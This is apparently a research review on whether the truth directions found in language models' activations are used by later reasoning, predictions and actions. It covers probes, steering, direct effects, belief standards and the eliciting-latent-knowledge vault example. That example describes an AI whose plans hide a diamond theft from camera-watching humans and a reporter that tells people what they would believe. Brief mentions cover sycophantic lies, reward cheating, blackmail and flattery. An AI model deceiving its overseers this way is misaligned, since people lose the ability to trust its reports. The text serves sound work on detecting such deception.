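# Testing a language model's truth features by what its reasoning, predictions and actions depend on

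## Truth directions, rival candidates and tests on the stated answer

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one). To compute these probabilities, it first turns the text into long lists of numbers, and researchers have found directions in those numbers that separate true statements from false ones. These directions matter because a model's answers can be a poor guide to the information inside it. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) mentions assistants that output more falsehoods when the prompt contains the biography of a less educated user, which is hard to explain by missing knowledge. Measurements taken inside the network could detect such cases.

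A direction that separates "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Australia" may track whether a statement is true, whether people generally believe it, or what the model is about to reply. On easy examples these coincide. Experimenters usually try to distinguish them by altering the direction while the model runs and observing its stated answer, which is the verdict it gives when asked whether a statement is true. They could also check for changes in the model's multi-step reasoning, its predictions and the actions it takes in a task. Whether these extra checks are worth the effort depends on how much the usual experiment misses.

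### Reading truth off the activations

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open 32-layer model from Meta. The model has a vector of 4,096 numbers for each input token. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them, so after any layer, a token's vector is the sum of its embedding (the numbers that stand for the token itself) and everything the layers so far have added. This running sum is called the residual stream, and its values on a particular input are called activations.

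A linear probe is about the simplest instrument one can point at an activation. Collect true and false statements, record the activation h at the last token of each (which can draw on all the words before it), and look for a direction w such that the probe score w · h comes out high for true statements and low for false ones. The dot means: multiply each number in h by the matching number in w, then add everything up. Poulis and colleagues fit

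p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ))

where μ is the mean activation over the training statements and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The fitted w is the truth direction of that layer. A cruder recipe skips the fitting: average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract. Marks and Tegmark call a probe built on this difference a mass-mean probe.

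*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives one plausible explanation of why a network trained only to predict text would develop such a direction. True statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model that tracks whether the text so far is true will predict the rest better. The paper's one-layer toy model memorised the facts within a few training steps, and the linear separation of true from false emerged much later.

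No single truth direction works across all layers and kinds of statement, though. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on simple statements about cities were almost perfect from layer 4 onward, but between layers 4 and 10 the same probes scored negated statements ("The city of Paris is not in Australia") exactly backwards. So a probe can score almost perfectly on its own test set while detecting something other than truth. One direction worked for both kinds of statement only in the middle layers, and true and false arithmetic statements separated even later.

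Pretraining consists largely of imitating human text, so truth probes probably capture an overlap between widely accepted belief and fact, as *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) concedes. The paper also leaves open whether models use the directions that these probes find.

### Steering, ablation and swapping

A probe only reads a model's activations, so an experimenter who wants to know whether the rest of the network uses what the probe reads needs an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the activations during a run.

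Shrink the residual stream to three numbers. Suppose a false statement leaves the activation h = (1, −2, 3), and the truth direction is w = (0.6, 0.8, 0), a vector of length 1. The probe score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−2) + 0 × 3 = −1, which the probe reads as "false". Steering adds a multiple of w. At strength 2 the new activation is

(1, −2, 3) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2.2, −0.4, 3)

and its score is 1.32 − 0.32 = +1, or "true". The third number has not moved, and all later layers now compute from the altered vector. Ablation removes the component along w instead of pushing it: here that gives (1.6, −1.2, 3), with a score of 0, so the probe has nothing left to read. A swap exchanges two values. The experimenter records the score, or the whole activation, in a run on a true statement, writes it into the same place in a run on a false one, and can do the reverse as well.

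Ablating a direction may not remove the information it carries, because a network can store the same information in several directions. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) projected out one general truth direction, trained a new probe on what remained, and found another accurate direction orthogonal to the first. They repeated this several times, and accuracy stayed high throughout.

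Steering has a different problem, because how well a direction predicts truth reveals little about its effect on the model's output. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compares a family of directions that runs from a statistically tuned discriminant to the plain difference of means. Each direction was applied at a strength that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount, so that none could do better merely by disturbing the model more. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for reading differed from the best for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, and steering favoured directions nearer the difference of means. Ying and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on factual questions and measured the gap in log-probability between the right answer and a plausible wrong one.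 Directions specific to one kind of truth widened the gap by 0.05 on average, while the general direction, which predicted truth across every domain they tried, narrowed it by 0.07. These effects are small, and the general direction mixed in some variation to do with flattery, which may explain why it narrowed the gap.

### A few candidates and a few missing bits

Contrast-consistent search looks for truth directions without using any labels. It seeks a direction on which a statement and its negation receive opposite values. Collin Burns, who had just helped develop the method, recognized in 2022 that it could find the wrong feature. Representing what a human would say is true helps a model predict the human text it is trained on, and that feature also takes opposite values for a statement and its negation. Burns guessed that models at the time might represent little more than this. More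 optimistically, he thought a much stronger model would also represent what it "actually" believes.

Burns's hope depended on the list being short. Whether a statement is true, and whether a human would call it true, are useful to track in almost any text. Whether Bill Gates would call it true is only occasionally useful, so a model would not need to compute it on every input. If a search could find all the truth-like features that a model represents consistently, and the model's own belief were among them, one bit of further information would identify it among two features, and three bits among eight. Burns expected between one and three bits to remain, and did not think ten (1,024 features) would be very different. He suggested that one bit might come from questions that the model can answer and no human can. On these, the "what a human would say" feature should be near fifty-fifty while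 the belief feature is confident.

The members of such a list are candidate features. The two that matter most are a world-model feature, which tracks how things are according to the model, and a human-simulation feature, which tracks what people would say or believe.

Consistency under negation rules out much less than it seems to. For any division of statements into two groups, however arbitrary, some probe (not necessarily a linear one) satisfies the condition perfectly and reproduces that division. There may also be many candidate features, since a model that can imitate many speakers might have a truth-like feature for each of them. Some of these could be imagined speakers who know as much as the model does, and the fifty-fifty trick doesn't help rule out their features.

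Evidence from current models supports the idea that rival candidates exist but doesn't show how many there are. Ying and colleagues found truth directions at every level of generality in one network, from ones that work for all kinds of statement to ones that work for only one kind. Probes trained on ordinary truths did barely better than chance on sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its original answer to agree with the user. They ranked honest answers above lies about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for chance.

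Role-play can also make a model's statements diverge from a probe's scores. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to speak as historical figures such as Darwin. They then used a probe to score claims that are now known to be false but that the figure would have accepted, such as the claim that a luminiferous aether transmits light. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, fine-tuning on in-character answers raised the score of these claims by only 0.05, although the model took on the persona's identity in 98% of test answers. If the probe's scores hardly change while the model's statements do, something else in the network must represent what the character would say.

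### The vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses a thought experiment about a diamond to explain why labelled examples may fail to supply the missing bits.

An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and actuators. Its core is a predictor that takes in the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. The system carries out the plan whose predicted footage looks best to humans. A plan too complicated for humans to follow might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that it still shows the diamond on its pedestal. Humans would see nothing wrong with the footage, but to predict it correctly, the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere, because the tampering produces the picture.

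So the designers add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and gives plain-language answers to questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They train it on easy cases, where people can be sure of the right answer. Two different kinds of reporter would do well on these cases. A direct translator converts the predictor's own representation of the situation into human terms. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's location and reports "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack". A human simulator uses only the footage and the actions to infer what a person who saw them would conclude, and reports that conclusion.

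The two reporters give the same answers on the easy cases, so they have the same training loss, and nothing in the data favours the translator. If the human labellers make mistakes, the data favour the simulator, which copies those mistakes. The reporters give different answers only on the case that matters, the well-hidden theft, and nobody has reliable labels for it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still frames the problem in terms of these two reporters.

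A truth probe is a small reporter of this kind. The direction it finds could be the world-model feature or the human-simulation feature, and if people are right about the training statements, the probe's accuracy can't be used to distinguish the two. The same problem arises with other labels that coincide during fitting. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes the same point about truth and the answer a model is instructed to give.

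### The usual causal test

The remaining test is causal. If a direction carries the model's representation of truth, shifting an activation along it should make the model treat a false statement as true. Most later work has followed Marks and Tegmark's version of this test.

Marks and Tegmark first swapped activations between two prompts to find out where to steer the model. One prompt labels two example statements as TRUE or FALSE and ends with the claim that Chicago is in Canada, followed by "This statement is:". The other replaces Chicago with Toronto, which makes the claim true. The researchers ran LLaMA-2-13B on the Toronto prompt, saved its activations, and then ran the Chicago prompt with one activation at a time replaced by its Toronto counterpart. Replacements in three regions shifted the odds of TRUE against FALSE. The first region, over the city's name, probably just encodes which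 city it is. The second covers the end of the statement and its full stop. The third is at the end of the prompt, where activations decoded directly already gave words like "true", so it holds the answer the model is about to give. Marks and Tegmark concluded that the second region probably represents whether the statement is true, and steered there.

The truth directions came from statements about cities and other simple topics, and the test used a different topic, claims about what Spanish words mean. For each direction the researchers added a fixed dose, just enough to carry the average false statement to the average true one as the probe scores them, and then measured the difference P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) in the model's answer. They report the result as a normalised indirect effect:

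NIE = (difference after steering − difference for false statements) / (difference for true statements − difference for false statements)

If the difference averages −0.6 for false statements and +0.6 for true ones, and steering raises the average for false statements to +0.42, the NIE is 1.02 / 1.2 = 0.85. An NIE of 0 means that steering had no effect, and 1 means that the steered model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones without steering. For steering in the opposite direction, true and false statements swap roles in the calculation.

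| Direction | 13B: false→true | 13B: true→false | 70B: false→true | 70B: true→false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean, cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Logistic regression, same statements | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Mass-mean, likely versus unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The top row is strong evidence that the direction affects the model's verdict. It transfers from geography to vocabulary and moves the verdict most of the way between true and false in both models. The second row shows again that probes with similar classification accuracy can differ in how well they steer the model, since the logistic probes classified the Spanish statements about as accurately as the mass-mean probes did.

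The bottom row is a reason to doubt that a direction represents truth just because it moves the verdict. That direction came from text with no factual content, in which the last token was either the most likely continuation or the hundredth most likely. It still achieved 0.70 in the smaller model. Marks and Tegmark point out that true Spanish statements also tend to be probable (the correlation is 0.95), which may account for some of the effect, but they list the result among their open questions. They also acknowledge that, with simple and uncontroversial statements, they cannot distinguish truth from "commonly believed".

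Later experiments used stronger steering and switched answers more consistently. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) computed the difference in activations between true and false completions at the last token of the prompt, immediately before a Yes-or-No answer, and used it to steer four models on held-out prompts. Across eight datasets, with and without supporting context, SmolLM3-3B switched its answer every time and Mistral-Nemo-12B at least 98% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B also switched at least 98% of the time in every condition but one, where the rate was 71%. Qwen3-4B was much less consistent, with rates from 11% to 100%. These are best-case rates, since each comes from the layer and steering strength that produced the most switching. The vectors also come from the position right before the answer, where a representation of truth is very hard to distinguish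 from a decision about which word to output, because steering either one would switch the label.

Suppose a model works like the vault system with a human simulator attached. A world-model feature feeds its planning and predictions, and a separate human-simulation feature feeds its reply whenever someone asks whether a statement is true. Steering the human-simulation feature would flip TRUE to FALSE every time, with an NIE close to 1, while steering the world-model feature would leave the verdict unchanged. An experimenter who looked only at the verdict would therefore choose the wrong candidate. The test reliably finds the report-driving feature, the one that controls what the model states, whether that feature tracks the world or people's opinion of it. The test also can't distinguish a feature that feeds only the verdict from one on which the whole network relies. Telling them apart requires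 looking at a feature's other downstream consumers, the later computations that read it and whose results depend on its value.

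## What counts as a downstream consumer of a feature

Let F be a candidate feature at some layer of a language model, and let R be the model's stated answer. One path leads from F to R through the later layers, which turn the feature into a verdict. Other paths may lead from F to other results, C1 to Ck, such as the conclusion of a calculation, the predicted next line of a log, or the choice of one action over another. R may also affect each C, because the model takes its own earlier output as input, and anything it writes after "TRUE" can depend on that word.

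Because of this last arrow, a change in C after a change in F doesn't show that C reads F, since F may have affected C through the answer.

### Holding the answer fixed

Write f for the feature's original value and f′ for the new one, and let C be a number, such as the probability of an action. The total effect of the change on C is

TE = E[C | set F = f′] − E[C | set F = f]

where E is the average over runs, and "set" means that the experimenter imposes the value. The direct effect compares the same two settings, but the experimenter also imposes the same answer r on both:

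DE(r) = E[C | set F = f′, set R = r] − E[C | set F = f, set R = r]

Statisticians call this the controlled direct effect. James Robins was using such contrasts by 1986, according to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015).

Two hypothetical models must each say whether a footbridge is open and then choose between the bridge and a ferry. In both, setting F to "true" makes the model state TRUE in 95% of runs, and setting it to "false" makes it state TRUE in 5%. Model A's choice depends only on its written answer. It takes the bridge 80% of the time after TRUE and 10% of the time after FALSE, so it takes the bridge in 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 76.5% of runs when F is "true" and in 13.5% when F is "false". The total effect of F on its choice is the difference, 0.63. Model B's choice depends on F alone, but it also takes the bridge in 76.5% of runs when F is "true" and 13.5%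 when F is "false", so the total effect is again 0.63.

If we write TRUE into the transcript in every run, whatever the model would have said, model A takes the bridge 80% of the time for both values of F, so the direct effect of F is 0. In model B, the direct effect is still 0.63. We can tell only from the direct effect that F has a consumer other than the report in model B but not in model A.

The experimenter should try more than one answer. A cautious model might take the ferry whenever the transcript contains FALSE. DE(FALSE) would then be 0, even if the choice depended heavily on F when the transcript contained TRUE. Under Judea Pearl's definition in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), a direct effect exists if it appears in at least one setting of the other variables.

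Deciding what R includes is harder. Marks and Tegmark found that activations at the end of the prompt already held the upcoming answer. Later computations could use these activations even if the experimenter overwrote the printed word, so R should include them too. But if R includes too much, the experimenter may freeze part of the path from F to C and miss a real consumer.

Another option is to fix the answer in each run at what the model would have given without the intervention. This gives the natural direct effect, which *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) describes as the effect with the path into the intermediate variable deactivated. The experimenter can run the network on the same input twice, recording R without the intervention and then writing it into the run with the intervention. Medical researchers can't do this because they can't observe the same patient both with and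 without the treatment.

The stated answer is itself a consumer of any feature that drives it. Any other result C is a downstream consumer of F, on a given set of inputs, if it meets three conditions:

- the network computes C after F, in a later layer or at a later token;
- DE(r) differs from 0 for at least one answer r;
- the change in C fits the new value of F.

### Decodable information, information in use, and damage

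A successful probe establishes none of these conditions. Training a probe amounts to estimating the mutual information between an activation and a property, as *Probing Classifiers* (2021) explains. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing the activation h reduces uncertainty about the property Z:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

If half the statements are true, the entropy of the truth label, H(Z), is 1 bit. If a probe's average loss on new statements is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about whether a statement is true. The rest of the network might still not use any of that information.

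In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a set of a language model's activations represents a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for an activation to misrepresent the property. To test use, Harding proposes reducing the information while leaving everything else in the activation unchanged, then checking whether performance gets worse "in an expected way".

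An example from one of Harding's referees shows why the last clause matters. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. An experimenter then ablates what seems to be the feature for singular and plural. If the model now gives each verb 50%, it has lost the distinction that the feature was supposed to carry. If it instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its prediction may be worse, but it still treats the subject as singular, so the intervention has damaged something else.

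In the footbridge case, changing F from "true" to "false" should make the model choose the ferry instead of the bridge. Incoherent output, or a random choice between the two, would count as damage. A swap is more informative than an ablation because it should produce one particular new result. An ablation should only make the model less certain, which many kinds of damage would also do.

An intervention on a feature can change a model's behaviour in the expected way for the wrong reason. Harding imagines that BERT, an older language model, is choosing between "waves" and "wave" in "The man with the children ___ at us". An experimenter removes the information about which nouns are singular, and BERT then rates the two verbs about equally likely, as expected. But the intervention may instead have had this effect by scrambling BERT's analysis of the sentence's grammar, so that it can no longer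 identify the subject. Harding therefore requires that probes for other properties give nearly the same readings before and after the intervention. She also suggests comparing the intervention with random changes of the same size. Another check is to test inputs on which the property is irrelevant, since the model's behaviour on these should stay the same.

The opposite error is to miss a feature that the network uses because the ablation left the same information readable in other directions. This happened to Ying and colleagues. Harding therefore wants an ablation to leave no plausible probe able to read the information, which in practice means testing a sample of probes.

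### Marking a sentence as true and carrying its content

Suppose a model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Its middle layers compute "spider", and later layers turn "spider" into "eight". If an experimenter replaces the "spider" feature with "ant" and the answer changes to "six", the later layers are reading the feature and responding appropriately. But the feature represents the concept of a spider and doesn't mark any sentence as true. The model could do the whole calculation without representing whether "The animal that spins webs is a spider" is true.

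The philosopher Frank Ramsey made a related point about the word "true" in Ramsey and Moore's symposium *Facts and Propositions* (1927). To say it is true that Caesar was murdered, he argued, is to say no more than that Caesar was murdered. The word is harder to remove when someone refers to statements without listing them, as in "he is always right". Ramsey's subject was language, so this is no evidence about neural networks, but it suggests where a truth mark might be useful. A model that simply has the information that the bridge is closed can plan around it. A model that has two contradictory notices about the bridge must evaluate them as claims, and a mark on each would help it choose. (Whether it then acts on its own evaluation is a further matter, which depends on what later sections call recruitment.)

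Experiments can go wrong in two ways. A researcher might change a concept in the middle of a calculation, see the conclusion change, and count this as evidence about a truth direction. Or they might steer a truth direction, see no change in a task, and conclude that the model represents the world elsewhere, when the task may have needed only the content of a claim and not whether it was true. A fair test of a truth direction needs a task that depends on whether some claim is true, and a way to check that the model hasn't done the task without using that direction.

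### Four standards for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) look for a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false, where the model uses this tag, together with other information, to determine its output. They propose four standards, each a matter of degree, that the tag would have to meet to count as a belief.

Accuracy means the decoded values are mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs. A high score may depend on the choice of test statements. Herrmann and Levinstein earlier examined probes that scored over 80% on common facts. When they added negated sentences, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

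Coherence covers logical consistency, stability under rephrasing, and extension to compound sentences. For example, "the cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same value as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Testers can check coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it must be even or odd.

Uniformity means that one decoding method works across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein treat it as a practical requirement, since a representation that needed a new decoder for every subject would be of little help to anyone studying the model. They saw weak evidence against uniformity in Marks and Tegmark's results, and the reversed scores that Poulis and colleagues found for negated statements also suggest a lack of it.

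A good human-simulation feature could do well on the first three standards, because people are right about most settled facts, are roughly consistent, and have opinions on nearly everything. Distinguishing it from a world-model feature therefore depends mostly on the fourth standard, use.

Use means that the model tends to rely on the representation, in a role appropriate for belief, when determining its output. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate this with two imagined interventions. In the first, someone going out in the rain wants to stay dry and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. After the experimenter pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, the model recommends the newspaper, which offers at least some temporary protection. In the second, a buyer who wants to save money can get similar record players for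 $50 or $75. After the experimenter pushes the activation for "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsity, the model recommends the $75 one, "because it is cheaper".

These changes would be content-appropriate, because the altered model's advice is still aimed at keeping the person dry or saving the buyer money, and is wrong only where the altered belief would make it wrong. If the model had recommended the apple, damage would be the better explanation. The examples also go beyond the usual causal test, because neither prompt includes a question about whether something is true.

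The proposed intervention works only if there is a tag to change. The umbrella prompt doesn't contain the sentence "umbrellas help keep people dry", and a model might recommend the umbrella because its representation of umbrellas already includes keeping off rain, without ever tagging such a sentence. The intervention would then have nothing to act on, even though the model uses what it knows about umbrellas.

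The principle behind the examples is that a model whose beliefs become truer should usually get better at its tasks, whatever they are. True beliefs help a model that aims to deceive as well as one that aims to tell the truth, though the two will say different things. Experimenters therefore have a reason to look beyond the stated answer, which depends on the model's aims as well as its beliefs. But this is only a tendency. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a mostly inaccurate representation can still support robust success within one kind of task. A drop in performance on a single task is therefore weak evidence that the new value is false, and drops across several tasks are stronger evidence.

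Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that no comprehensive tests for use exist across domains and tasks. They attribute this to how poorly a model's overall algorithm is understood. When an intervention changes a feature for singular or plural, it is obvious which word in the output should change, but a belief can affect behaviour in many ways. The intervention they cite from real models is Marks and Tegmark's, which measures the effect on the model's verdict about whether a statement is true.

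Their list overlaps with Harding's. They match her information criterion to accuracy and her use criterion to their own. They consider her misrepresentation criterion redundant, since anything that can tag a sentence as true can tag the wrong one. Their coherence and uniformity criteria have no general counterpart for grammatical properties. *Representation in large language models* also rejects misrepresentation as a criterion, and would avoid defining representation relative to a task, which Harding does. Her task-relative definition is useful for finding consumers, because a model may use a feature in one task but not in another. However, her framework treats everything after the activation as one downstream system, so a feature that affected only the report could pass her use test on a true-or-false task.

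A feature can also meet the standard of use without meeting all the others. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies all four standards to the emotion representations that researchers have found in language models. The evidence is strongest for use, because interventions on these representations change how often models cheat on their reward, resort to blackmail or flatter the user. Uniformity is not yet established, and accuracy has no direct analogue, because there is no standard of correctness for an emotion. So a feature can affect a good deal of behaviour beyond the model's statements without being a belief about anything.

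One premise of the 2024 paper is out of date. Herrmann and Levinstein thought language models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs by itself, partly because the models did no long-term planning. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a hidden belief state from what models do when they screen patients for kidney disease, play the deception game Werewolf and forecast the results of social science experiments. In these settings, the inferred beliefs helped predict the behaviour of highly capable models. Experimenters can use such beliefs to test a candidate feature, although the method doesn't locate one. If the feature carries the belief, changing the feature should shift behaviour in the way the inferred belief predicts.

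### Content from consumers and from success

In the philosophy of mind, "consumer" is a term from Ruth Millikan's theory of content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a representation as standing between a producer that generates it and a consumer that responds to it. Natural selection or learning has fitted the two together. The representation's content is the condition that must hold for the consumer to perform its function in the way that explains why such consumers survived. For example, when a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive for cover. Diving helps them only if there is danger nearby, so the splash means danger at that time and place. Similarly, a frog's visual system produces a signal in response to small, dark, moving things, and the frog's tongue shoots out. This helped earlier frogs because such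 things were often food, so for Millikan the signal means frog food.

On this theory, two signals could respond to exactly the same inputs but mean different things, because their consumers succeeded for different reasons. The theory is therefore relevant to candidate features that agree on all the training statements.

Paul Pietroski objects to Millikan's theory with a story about the kimu, colour-blind creatures. A mutation puts some of them into a brain state B when they see red, and they enjoy it so much that they climb the nearest hill every morning to look at the rising sun or red flowers. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. Millikan's theory implies that B means "no snorf here". Yet a kimu with the mutation may never have seen a snorf, and it would eagerly join a crowd of snorf if someone planted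 a red flag among them. Pietroski concludes that B means red.

Millikan accepts the implication. She replies that a state need not represent what causes it. If it had to, a tortoise could never represent something as food, since nobody can see that a thing is nutritious. Carolyn Price adds that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. Millikan's reply is consistent, but the flag example still shows that a state's present causes can suggest a different content from the history of its usefulness. Intervening on a network reveals only which computations read a feature now. The feature's function, in Millikan's sense, would also depend on the network's training, and Harding notes that this function is hard to specify when a model is trained in several stages with different objectives.

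Success semantics defines content through successful action, without Millikan's appeal to evolutionary history. It comes from Ramsey's remark about a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. The avoidance is useful if and only if the caterpillars are poisonous, so Ramsey suggested that one might call it a belief that they are poisonous. He had only such simple cases in mind and set them aside to discuss beliefs expressed in words. J. T. Whyte extended the idea to all beliefs in 1990. In his version, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the action it causes, in combination with a desire, will fulfil that desire. Nanay (2012) quotes and criticises this version in *Success semantics*.

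A standard objection is that no action depends on one belief alone. Someone who goes to the cupboard for cookies relies on beliefs about where the cupboard is and what is in it, and the trip could fail if any of these is false. Defenders reply that each belief combines with different beliefs in different actions, and that its content is what all those actions require to succeed when the other beliefs are true. Nanay compares this to solving simultaneous equations. The same reasoning supports testing a feature on several consumers, since a result from one task may depend on whatever else that task involves.

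The cupboard may also be locked, and then the trip fails even though every belief behind it is true. Whyte answered that people who act also believe that nothing will get in their way. Nanay objects that this answer is empty if the extra belief is defined as whatever would guarantee success. If it is only what people need to be motivated, he finds it insufficient, since people often try things that may not work. He keeps the theory only for the simple states that directly guide action. González de Prado Salas (2018) argues in *Still Unsuccessful* that problems remain even after such revisions.

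These difficulties matter less for an experiment on a network than for a theory of content. The experimenter compares two runs that differ in one feature, so an obstacle such as the locked cupboard is present in both. A difference in how often the model succeeds is enough, and nothing has to guarantee success. The experimenter does need to know what would count as success. The umbrella prompt makes this clear by stating that the person doesn't want to get wet.

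## The argument that use for getting things right picks out the world model

Suppose an experimenter has found which computations read a feature. They still need a reason to think that these consumers reveal what the feature represents. One reason is that different uses reward different things. People may reward a statement because they agree with it, but a ship reaches harbour only if its course avoids the rocks. A feature that guides the ship well should therefore track rocks, and not opinions about rocks. In steps, the argument is:

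1. Some tasks reward being right where human opinion is wrong.
2. A model that succeeds at these tasks must have an internal state that tracks the world.
3. The processes that produce its success must read that state.
4. A human-simulation feature serves only the model's statements.
5. Therefore, if results across such tasks depend on a candidate feature, it is the world-model feature.

None of the four premises is true of every task and every model, and the restrictions they need determine which tasks are worth testing.

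### Tasks on which a shared mistake is costly

In a hypothetical bay, every published chart shows the eastern channel as clear, although a sandbank now blocks it. A model that plans ships' routes has both the charts and a table of recent depth soundings. If it relies on the charts, the ship runs aground. If it works out from the soundings that the channel is blocked, the ship avoids the sandbank, whatever anyone thinks about the channel. The claim "the eastern channel is clear" is a disagreement item, which is a case where two candidate features give different values. Here the human-simulation feature gives "true" and the world-model feature gives "false".

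But language models learn mostly by predicting text that people wrote. If the charts are wrong, the pilot books and exam answers that copy them are wrong too, and a model predicts that text best by using the mistaken belief. Knowing about the sandbank could even make some of its predictions worse.

But text also records what happens to people who are mistaken. The next line of the harbour log may record that the ship ran aground in the eastern channel, and a model that represented only the crew's beliefs would not predict that line. Burns considered a model that learns to predict news articles from their publication dates. To predict next month's articles well, it would have to predict the events themselves, because the forecasts people publish this month are often wrong.

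A sceptic can answer that people also wrote the log and the news, so the model may represent only what people would write after finding out what happened. For anything people find out, that is nearly the same as the truth. The two differ on facts that nobody ever discovers, such as a perfectly hidden theft, but representing those facts would do little to help a model predict text.

Also, the first premise is safe only for tasks in which the outcome itself sets the reward, as when a computer checks whether a program passes its tests. *Teaching ML to Answer Questions Honestly* and *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* both point out that when people grade the answers, the incentive can reverse, because the graders' mistakes favour a model that predicts their judgments.

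### Tracking the truth as a means

Some critics of language models argue that a system that only predicts which words follow which has no use for truth. Levinstein and Herrmann think this confuses a goal with the means to it. An investor may care only about returns, but still needs accurate beliefs about companies to get them. Decision theory separates the two. An agent picks the action a with the highest expected utility,

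EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s)

where the sum runs over possible states of the world s, P is the agent's probability for each state, and U is how much the agent values the result. Accuracy is not part of U, but an inaccurate P leads to poor choices. If the eastern channel saves one hour when it is clear and running aground costs 100 hours, the expected gain from taking it is 1 − 101p hours, where p is the probability that it is blocked. At p = 0.001, which is roughly what a person with a chart would assume, the gain is 0.9 hours. At p = 0.9, after a look at the soundings, it is a loss of about 90 hours.

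Levinstein and Herrmann accept that a system can succeed without accurate beliefs. In some strategic situations, evolution favours organisms that misperceive what is at stake, and in others it does not favour learning about the environment before acting. They conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

For some agents, mathematics gives a firmer answer. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives a goal made up of sub-goals, such as "reach A, then B", and chooses actions to achieve it. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and a world model is an approximation of these probabilities. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals it puts in sequence. Suppose that, for every goal of depth up to n, the agent succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often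 as the best possible agent. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can then estimate each probability P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and a failure rate δ of 0.2, the bound is about 0.11 at depth 51 and 0.056 at depth 201.

The proof offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose that opening a valve fills a tank 70% of the time. With its first action, the agent must commit to one of two results over the next ten attempts: the tank fills at most k times, or it fills more than k times. When k is 6, "more than 6" is the better bet, with a probability of 65%. When k is 7, "at most 7" is better, with a probability of 62%. A perfectly competent agent therefore switches from "more than k" to "at most k" as k goes from 6 to 7, which puts the probability of filling the tank near 7/10. The agent never states a probability,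 so this estimate of what it knows comes entirely from its choices. More attempts make the estimate finer.

This is a good reply to the suspicion that success might rest on a large collection of habits rather than anything like a world model. If the habits cover enough multi-step goals, an outsider can reconstruct a world model from them. The agent doesn't have to be competent at every goal. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the probabilities with a low average error from agents that failed completely at some goals. Their theorem assumes an agent that sees the whole state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. However, agents that act at random yield a less accurate estimate and must have a failure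 rate below one half.

The result does not hold for short tasks. If a goal only has to be met immediately after the agent's first action, even an optimal agent's choices may reveal nothing about the probabilities. The second premise is therefore better supported for tasks with several dependent steps than for single questions.

A world model also need not include the fact that a tester asks about. The error in an estimate of a rare transition's probability can be large compared with the probability itself, so an agent may never learn that transition. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" remains ambiguous and that such a model need not capture every aspect of the environment. For example, a model that plans routes well may represent the depth of every channel but not why some are shallow.

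### Having the information and reading it

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem shows that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. For example, a policy could be an enormous table that lists the best action for every goal and situation. An outsider could calculate the transition probabilities from the table, but no entry contains a probability, and looking up an action doesn't use one. So the theorem supports the second premise but does not show whether the third is true.

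Causation partly supports the third premise. If the model's routes avoid the sandbank when there is one and use the channel when there isn't, some state between the input and the route must vary with the sandbank, and the choice of route must depend on that state. But the state might exist only for route planning, or be one of several copies of the same information. The argument therefore shows that a successful process reads some state that tracks the world, but not that it reads the one the experimenter has found.

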